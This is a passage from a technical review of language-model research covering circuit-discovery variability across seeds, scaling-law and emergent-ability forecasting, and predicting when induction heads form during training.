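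*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C, which is the kind of task that induction heads perform. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

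The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Several results count against the usual interpretation of such differences, which is that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also worked. Repeated extractions within a single band gave different circuits that did the same thing.

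To check that their procedure could detect differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signaled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should answer from memory. In six networks that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, the procedure found circuits that differed both in their connections and in what they did. The negative result on copying is still limited, because the tests could have missed very small effects or differences inside a single component.

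Two quite different and incomplete circuits can both seem to explain a behaviour when researchers score them with a lenient test. Such a test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the algorithm removed, while a strict test keeps only the selected connections. The lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Other work suggests that the problem is general. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues that listed all the candidate explanations for toy networks and found that several incompatible ones met the usual criteria. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, in which rephrasing the prompts alone markedly changed a discovered circuit.

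Anani and colleagues address this by deleting examples at random, rerunning the search many times, and keeping a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each example is deleted with probability p, a component that is kept is guaranteed to still be kept after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. When τ and p are both 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not retraining the model from another seed.

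### Which differences are between the models

To compare circuits between seeds fairly, researchers need a baseline from running circuit discovery repeatedly on a single model, just as they do when comparing sparse autoencoder features. Testing whether the circuits do the same job is also more informative than counting the connections they share.

The results on modular addition largely pass this test. The clock and pizza formulas predict different output scores, which researchers can check without searching for a circuit. Chughtai and colleagues' finding that runs use different representations also rests partly on output scores over all possible inputs, so it probably holds even if Stander and colleagues are right about the underlying calculation. The differences in circuit size among the recurrent networks hold because He and colleagues tested every set of units. The differences among the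 GPT-2 seeds in how well the best pair of heads works also hold, but the jump from two heads to three depends on the threshold.

In the Pythia models, the evidence that the algorithm persists is stronger than the evidence that its heads change. An unstable search could produce some of the apparent turnover in heads even if the model had not changed, but it is much less likely to find the same mechanism repeatedly by accident. A similar doubt applies to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that different copying prompts rely on partly different heads within a single run. Where several heads do nearly the same job, small differences between prompts could change which ones rank as most important.

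## Forecasting the capabilities of a large model from smaller ones

The largest models take too much compute to train twice, so developers forecast their performance from smaller runs. This is harder than predicting a repeat of a finished run because the configuration changes along with the seed. Forecasts of the loss have worked well over very large increases in compute. Forecasts of particular capabilities work for some tasks and fail for others. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the way people score them.

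### Extrapolating the loss

A common scaling law is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches c, the part that no amount of compute removes. The forecaster trains several small models with the same recipe, finds the values of a, b and c that best match their losses, and then puts the compute of the planned model into the formula.

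Suppose three small models use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the planned compute, and their losses are 2.991, 2.581 and 2.256. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.410 and the second by 0.325, which is 0.79 times as much. Under the formula this ratio stays the same, so the four remaining tenfold increases would lower the loss by about 0.75 more, to 1.50.

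The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 0.01 higher, perhaps because of an unlucky seed, the same calculation would give 1.58. A real fit uses more runs, so individual errors partly cancel.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without any partial results. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows it on a plot, but gives no numerical error.

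OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the programming test. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. Across a set of problems, OpenAI found approximately that

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

with α and k positive. Measuring the pass rate over many attempts reveals progress that a single attempt would miss, such as a rise from one success in 1,000 to one in 100. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the others into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

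Converting an average of the logarithms of pass rates into a test score requires knowing how the pass rates are spread over the problems. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

The method also requires every small model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast an ability that the small models lack completely.

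Even when small models show a trend, it can reverse. One example from OpenAI is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 did much better.

OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training. The report presents the forecasts and results together, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about when it made the forecasts. The company said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same.

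### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. These abilities appeared at widely different amounts of training compute, as a few of the paper's examples show. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
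|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out working in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction, from examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, from examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

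GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. This diagnosis was mistaken, because Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and more compute. The two addition tasks suggest that the threshold also depends on what researchers do with a model. Wei and colleagues say that better data could lower a threshold, and they don't claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

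The main objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps mostly come from scoring rules that turn steady improvement into a sudden one. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each right with probability p, and errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers entirely right |
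|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

An improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 per token therefore raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60, while the earlier and larger improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 raises it by only about 0.11. A small test makes early improvement even harder to detect. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so it will appear to lack the ability altogether.

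Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still required a perfect answer but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

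"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. The paper's experiments on GPT-3 are better evidence because they score the same outputs under different rules.

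Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact match can hide gradual progress, and that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was already improving while the score was still at chance. But they pointed out that scores also jump on many classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string that has to be perfect. They added that steady improvement in the loss isn't enough to predict when the score will start to rise.

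Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw them on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probability of the right answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule. The two clusters of addition runs that Zhao and colleagues found also persisted under a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites such clusters as evidence that some jumps are real. Krakauer and colleagues mention another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt, and that this one improvement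 appears as many separate abilities.

Scoring rules therefore explain some of the jumps, and probably most of those in long arithmetic answers. This is of limited help to a forecaster, because people usually need the whole answer to be right. If a forecaster predicts that a model will get 99% of tokens right, give or take half a percentage point, the model's success rate on a 100-token answer could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

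### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though an answer is often a single letter and small errors don't compound as they would over a long answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices.

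Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if each of the other three gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability can't distinguish these cases.

Using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly a model's result on each question correlated with its training compute at each step of the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the right answer among all possible continuations. After they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% did. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

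The fluctuations don't cancel out in the average score, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each option on each question, not just the average probability of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign that this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

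This also qualifies the 2023 paper, in which switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the squared error of the probabilities, removed the jumps for one family of models. In the 2024 paper, the Brier score was hardly easier to predict from compute than the probabilities it is based on, so a measure that changes smoothly can still be hard to forecast.

### Using the loss as a stepping stone

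One remedy is to forecast in two steps. The first extrapolates the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions. The second converts task loss into accuracy using a curve, usually S-shaped, fitted to existing models. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), Meta's report on Llama 3 and a 2024 paper by Bhagia and colleagues both use this method.

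The first step relies on the loss changing smoothly. The second still has the problem of the wrong options, and it needs some models whose accuracy has already begun to rise, because many different curves fit equally well when every available model is on the flat part of the curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that task losses need a fixed set of answers, which many practical tasks lack. It also cites work in which models with nearly the same loss performed quite differently.

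Another approach predicts capabilities from pretraining loss instead of compute or model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss through larger size or longer training.

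On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K in English and Chinese), models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. MMLU and C-Eval still showed this change when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer.

A developer who knows that MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute another model will need to reach that loss. But the figure applies only to models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and finding it requires a model that has already crossed the threshold. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

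The relation also concerns average scores on broad benchmarks, not narrow abilities, which differed between Pythia runs with similar losses.

### Combining many families of models

A single model family usually contains only three to five sizes, too few to locate a steep rise in performance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 existing models from 21 families. Compute alone can't place these models on one scale, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

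Ruan and colleagues therefore reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to three numbers. The first, roughly an average of all the results, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models, and the three together for about 97%. If S is this list of three numbers for a model, E its error rate on a new task and C its compute, they assume that

log[E/(1 − E)] ≈ β·S + α and S ≈ θ log C + ν.

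The values of β and α depend on the task and are the same for all families. The values of θ and ν depend on the family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability.

They fitted the first relation to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 that had used more. Its forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They made the test harder for the two arithmetic tasks by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, because many of the smaller models could already do arithmetic almost perfectly. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well, and in this case outsiders could verify that they were made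 before the test.

But the forecaster needs to know S for the new model. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from a relation fitted to weaker models. The prediction used GPT-4's own results on simpler benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to estimate S from the second relation, which adds error and isn't available for a new family. The standard benchmarks also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC-Challenge.

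### Fine-tuning to reveal a coming ability

All these methods need at least a trace of the ability in existing models. Snell and colleagues looked for a way to forecast an ability when every available model is still at chance. They found that a model fine-tuned on a task starts to improve at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning data they used, the earlier in pretraining the improvement began. They describe performance as

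performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the rate of improvement after the turning point, and E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on D examples. They model the turning point as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted numbers (C is no longer compute). The procedure has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints from the pretraining of a small model.
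2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, and measure its performance.
3. Fit the two formulas to all the results together.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain, and read off the turning point for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true turning point (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Forecasts that used every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint succeeded on all four tasks. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could be. Forecasts succeeded up to 4.3 times the compute in advance on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA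 and 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammar. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although both an earlier and a later one succeeded.

On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, none of the three Llama 2 models solved more than 0.16% of them on the first attempt. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a larger Llama 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. This forecast remains unchecked because the largest open Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters.

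That turning point was only 0.15 nats of loss beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. So a forecast that was off by 0.1 nats, which would count as a success, could be wrong about the model size by a factor of two or more.

The approach also works only if someone has thought of the ability and collected training examples for it. It may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already nearly has or speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later.

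| Method | Reach tested | Reported result | Can it work if every available model fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in pass rate (OpenAI) | 1,000 times the compute | very accurate on most HumanEval groups, too high on the easiest | no |
| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | same turning point, about 2.2, at every size | no |
| Shared capability scores (Ruan and colleagues) | from models at or below the compute of Llama 2 7B up to Llama 3.1 405B | more accurate than compute alone | no, though slightly above chance can be enough |
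| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks | yes |

Forecasts therefore extend furthest for abilities that can already be measured. For a dangerous ability that no current model has, the best tested method can forecast up to about four times the compute of current models. Snell and colleagues say that high-stakes decisions may need much more warning.

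### How often the forecasts work

Successful forecasts of a few benchmarks could make capabilities seem more predictable than they are. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found a simple, smooth relation between the loss and the score on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

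The relation also depended on choices that might seem minor. Comparing models trained on different data requires measuring their loss on the same text. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, Lourie and colleagues found that switching this text from web text to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down as models grew in one study but improved smoothly in another, which offered a different number of answer options.

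The 39% depends on which tasks and models a study includes, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. One study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 46 tasks also come from a single earlier project. Lourie and colleagues say better methods might overcome some of the problems they found.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss, and reports predictable scaling on several popular benchmarks. Because no single formula fits every task, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network on the records of open models to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy measurements and the model's losses on individual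 tokens. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, and the network also worked on families of models it had not been trained on.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lourie and colleagues, who asked whether a trend has a simple shape, not how large the forecast errors are. A forecast that misses a trend can still be off by only a few points if the score barely changes. For the same reason, a low average error over many tasks doesn't show that a method can predict the rare large jump. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* predicts only which models will do better than others, which is easier and is often all a developer needs when choosing between training recipes.

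Most of these forecasts are for models straight after pretraining, and the later stage of training, called post-training, can change the result. OpenAI found that post-training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more recent studies in which post-training produced large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

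### One run at each size

The curves behind these forecasts generally have one run at each size, so they don't show how much the result would change with another seed. This matters little for the loss, which barely differs between repeated runs, but extrapolation magnifies the differences in benchmark scores. In the ten repeated 7-billion-parameter runs, ARC-Challenge scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between seeds. If scores varied that much at two sizes, a straight line through a single run at each, extended by two more steps of the same length, would give a forecast with a standard deviation of 2.9 points from the seeds alone. Some of the 28 irregular trends that Lourie and colleagues found could be partly due to seed noise, but measuring how much would require repeated runs.

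Stated margins of error usually leave out variation between training runs too. The range of 250 to 500 billion parameters for APPS reflects uncertainty in fitting the formulas to one set of models, not the possibility that Llama 2 would have had a different turning point if trained again at the same sizes. The Pythia runs learned to complete a string of numbers at quite different steps, so the turning point for a narrow ability may well vary from run to run.

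When only some training runs acquire an ability, the share that do might be easier to extrapolate than any single run's score, because that share mostly rose gradually with size in Zhao and colleagues' small transformers. Measuring it takes many runs at each of the smaller sizes.

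## Forecasting when a mechanism will form

Researchers use scaling laws to forecast how well a finished model will perform. They have also forecast when in training one internal mechanism, the induction head, will form. Some of these forecasts use only the training configuration, and others use early signs during the run.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "red fox sees red" and the model has to predict the next one. Two attention heads working together can raise the probability of "fox":

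1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The position of "fox" now holds a record that the preceding token was "red".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "red" with these records. The record at "fox" matches, so the head attends to "fox" and copies it into the prediction.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. A standard transformer needs two layers to apply it, because a head determines where to attend by comparing the contents of two positions, and without the first step the position of "fox" contains no information about "red".

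Researchers detect these heads with a prefix-matching score. They give the model n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, and measure

score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head places on position j when it is at position i. If the sequence is 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 4, a perfect induction head at the second 2 attends to the first 9. With n = 50, a perfect head scores 1 and a head that attends evenly to everything so far scores about 0.014. The tokens are random so that the head can't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

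A high score doesn't show how the head finds its target. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes that copy's position to a later head, which attends to the token after it. A forecaster who watches only for previous-token heads could miss an induction head of this kind.

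### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In ordinary models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then hardly changed. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

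To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on a blend of each token and the one before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed almost all of their in-context learning. In the largest models, the evidence is only that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

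*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar jump in a small labelling task. The network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction circuits formed.

The 34 models provide little evidence about the effect of changing the seed, because each was trained once and models that used the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. The larger models also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the last, so the step at which a mechanism formed in them is uncertain by a factor of about two.

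A replication by Redwood Research, published as a comment on the paper, reliably found induction heads in small two-layer models, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% of the head's contribution to the loss. Replacing the induction head's attention with the simple matching rule preserved only about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two preceding tokens added another 10%. Predicting that these heads will form is therefore easier than predicting exactly what they will do.

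### A forecast from batch size and context length

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula to predict, before training starts, when induction heads will form. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with batch sizes of 4 to 512 sequences and context lengths of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They tracked the highest prefix-matching score in each model and fitted three straight segments to it, one flat, one rising and one levelling off. They took the first bend as the time of formation.

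They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where U is the number of updates (training steps), B the batch size and C the context length. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, but the model sees 55% more tokens before the heads form. Doubling the context reduces the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

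For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so U is about 574,000/(13.0 × 113), or 390 updates. Each update uses 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should form after about 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by a single author, reports that the best prefix-matching score in the public Pythia checkpoints was 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000. The heads therefore formed after 1.3 to 2.6 times the predicted number of updates, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

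The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues measured both times in tokens, which are updates multiplied by B and C. Because both times contain B × C, which varied several thousandfold between models, even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would correlate strongly with the results.

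Their cross-validation is more informative. They fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The formula explained 77–93% of the variance in the left-out models. This is still a fairly easy test, because the six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so a left-out Pythia model would usually have had similar models in the fitted set.

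Model size had no significant effect on timing, though the data don't rule out a moderate one. For a model ten times larger, the 95% confidence interval ranges from forming heads 26% earlier to forming them 33% later.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained six configurations with three seeds each, so the formula's errors can be compared with the effect of the seed. Their results are converted here from logarithms.

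| Batch size | Context length | Updates observed (average of three seeds) | Updates from the formula | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 8% |

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but in four of the six configurations the formula was off by more than the standard deviation between seeds. Most of the remaining uncertainty seems to come from the formula rather than chance, so a better formula could improve the forecast.

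The formula omits the learning rate, which was the same for all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. Results from the small models in the 2022 study suggest that it matters. Those models had a context of 8,192 tokens and used about a million tokens per update, so the formula predicts that induction heads would form at about 0.4 billion tokens. They formed after several times that many. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the delay, but the context was also four times longer than any used to fit the formula.

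Longer contexts might eventually slow the formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that sees a list of labelled items and has to give the label of one of them. They proved that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length when only the three parameters that make up the head are trained.

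The two results probably differ because a longer context has benefits in ordinary text that it lacks in the simplified task. In ordinary text, it puts more tokens into each update and includes more repetition, which both help the head form, though it also gives the head more positions to search. In the simplified task, each sequence has one prediction and always contains the answer, so a longer context only makes the search harder. Aoyama and colleagues saw hints of later formation at their longest contexts, and they warn that the formula may hold only until the benefits of a longer context run out.

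### When the heads never form

Models trained on ordinary text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer didn't form induction heads at all. More than 95% of the sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens, so the heads would rarely have been useful. Training also lasted long enough for them to form. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 16, the formula predicts that they form after about 9 million tokens, and training continued to a billion.

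Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two quantities to find out how much repetition is enough. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "red fox sees red fox chase red hen", three of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. Of those three, only the second "red" is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 1/3.

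Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than frequency. When 10% of tokens were repeats, the heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more but not at 10 or 20%. At a reliability of 10%, they never formed, even when 90% of tokens were repeats. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% has as many repeated pairs as text with the figures reversed, but only the first produced induction heads. The fitted boundary is

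reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

This boundary doesn't carry over to ordinary text. In the web text from the first experiment, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of about 17% and a reliability of 7%, well below the boundary, yet the heads formed. One possible reason is that repetition in ordinary text varies widely between words, which an average doesn't show. A surname may follow the same first name every time, whereas the word after "the" keeps changing. In the artificial text, every token had the same repetition rate.

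In another experiment, with fully artificial languages, induction heads didn't form when each token was drawn independently of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both set to 90%. That result depends on using the prefix-matching score to detect the heads. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain why other measures showed some induction-like behaviour in the same models.

### A forecast from inside the run

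To predict the differences between seeds, Howe watched for the previous-token head, which must form before the induction head can use it.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. He counted induction as present once a model was at least 2 nats better at predicting repeated tokens on two consecutive tests. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400. He used a first-layer head's previous-token score reaching 0.10 as the warning that induction would form.

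The runs triggered the alarm in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the way to the event. Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and induction was already forming when it triggered.

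To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe added 975 steps to the alarm time and used 15 of the runs to decide how wide the margin of error should be. The resulting interval was 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. He then fixed the rule and tested it on new configurations:

- with a wider model and less repetition in the text, the interval was right in 10 of 10 runs;
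- with a new artificial language, it was right in 9 of 10.

A constant forecast of step 6,525 for every seed would have done fairly well on the original 30 runs, with an error of at most 875 steps, or 13%. Someone already familiar with the configuration could have made that forecast before training began. Watching the run narrows the error to about 150 steps, but only once the run is about 85% of the way to the step where the mechanism forms.

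The 975-step delay also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 0.843. He therefore stopped using a fixed delay and predicted that induction would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. The prediction held in all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

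The new rule is more general but much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a 1,375-step range, from 6,105 to 7,480. That is almost four-fifths as wide as the 1,750-step range of the original 30 runs. The rule is mainly useful for a configuration nobody has tried before.

### Lead time and false alarms

Evaluating a warning system requires measuring both lead time and false alarms on the same rule, because a useless rule can do perfectly on one of them. A rule that sounds the alarm at step 1 of every run would have the longest possible lead time and never miss an event, and one that waits until the event is under way would never give a false alarm.

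False alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 runs will acquire some ability, and a rule gives an alarm in all five and in 10% of the other 95. It produces 14 or 15 alarms, roughly two thirds of them false.

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears, and ordinary training may not provide them. Howe created 15 for the first experiment. Ten trained two-layer models on the same language without any repetition, and five trained one-layer models, so induction couldn't form in any of them. The previous-token rule gave no false alarms in the ten two-layer models. Howe had expected some, but the language is so simple that looking at the previous token doesn't help a model predict the next one when there is nothing to copy.

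He then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful even without induction, because the next token depends partly on the previous one. In ten models that couldn't learn induction, the previous-token rule gave ten false alarms. The rule had worked earlier only because previous-token heads had no use in the first language except for induction. In ordinary language, the previous word helps with many predictions, so the second language was probably more realistic in this respect.

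To address this, Howe required a second sign at the same time, a slight early improvement in predicting repeated tokens. The combined rule gave no false alarms in those ten models. In the ten models that could learn induction, it ranked the formation times perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

Across all experiments, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 models that couldn't learn induction, as long as the rule suited the language. If we treat these as independent runs of a single test, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Howe posted his predictions publicly before running the tests, but in his own repository rather than an independent registry. All the evidence concerns one ability, and researchers already knew its precursor.

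### Warning signs for grokking

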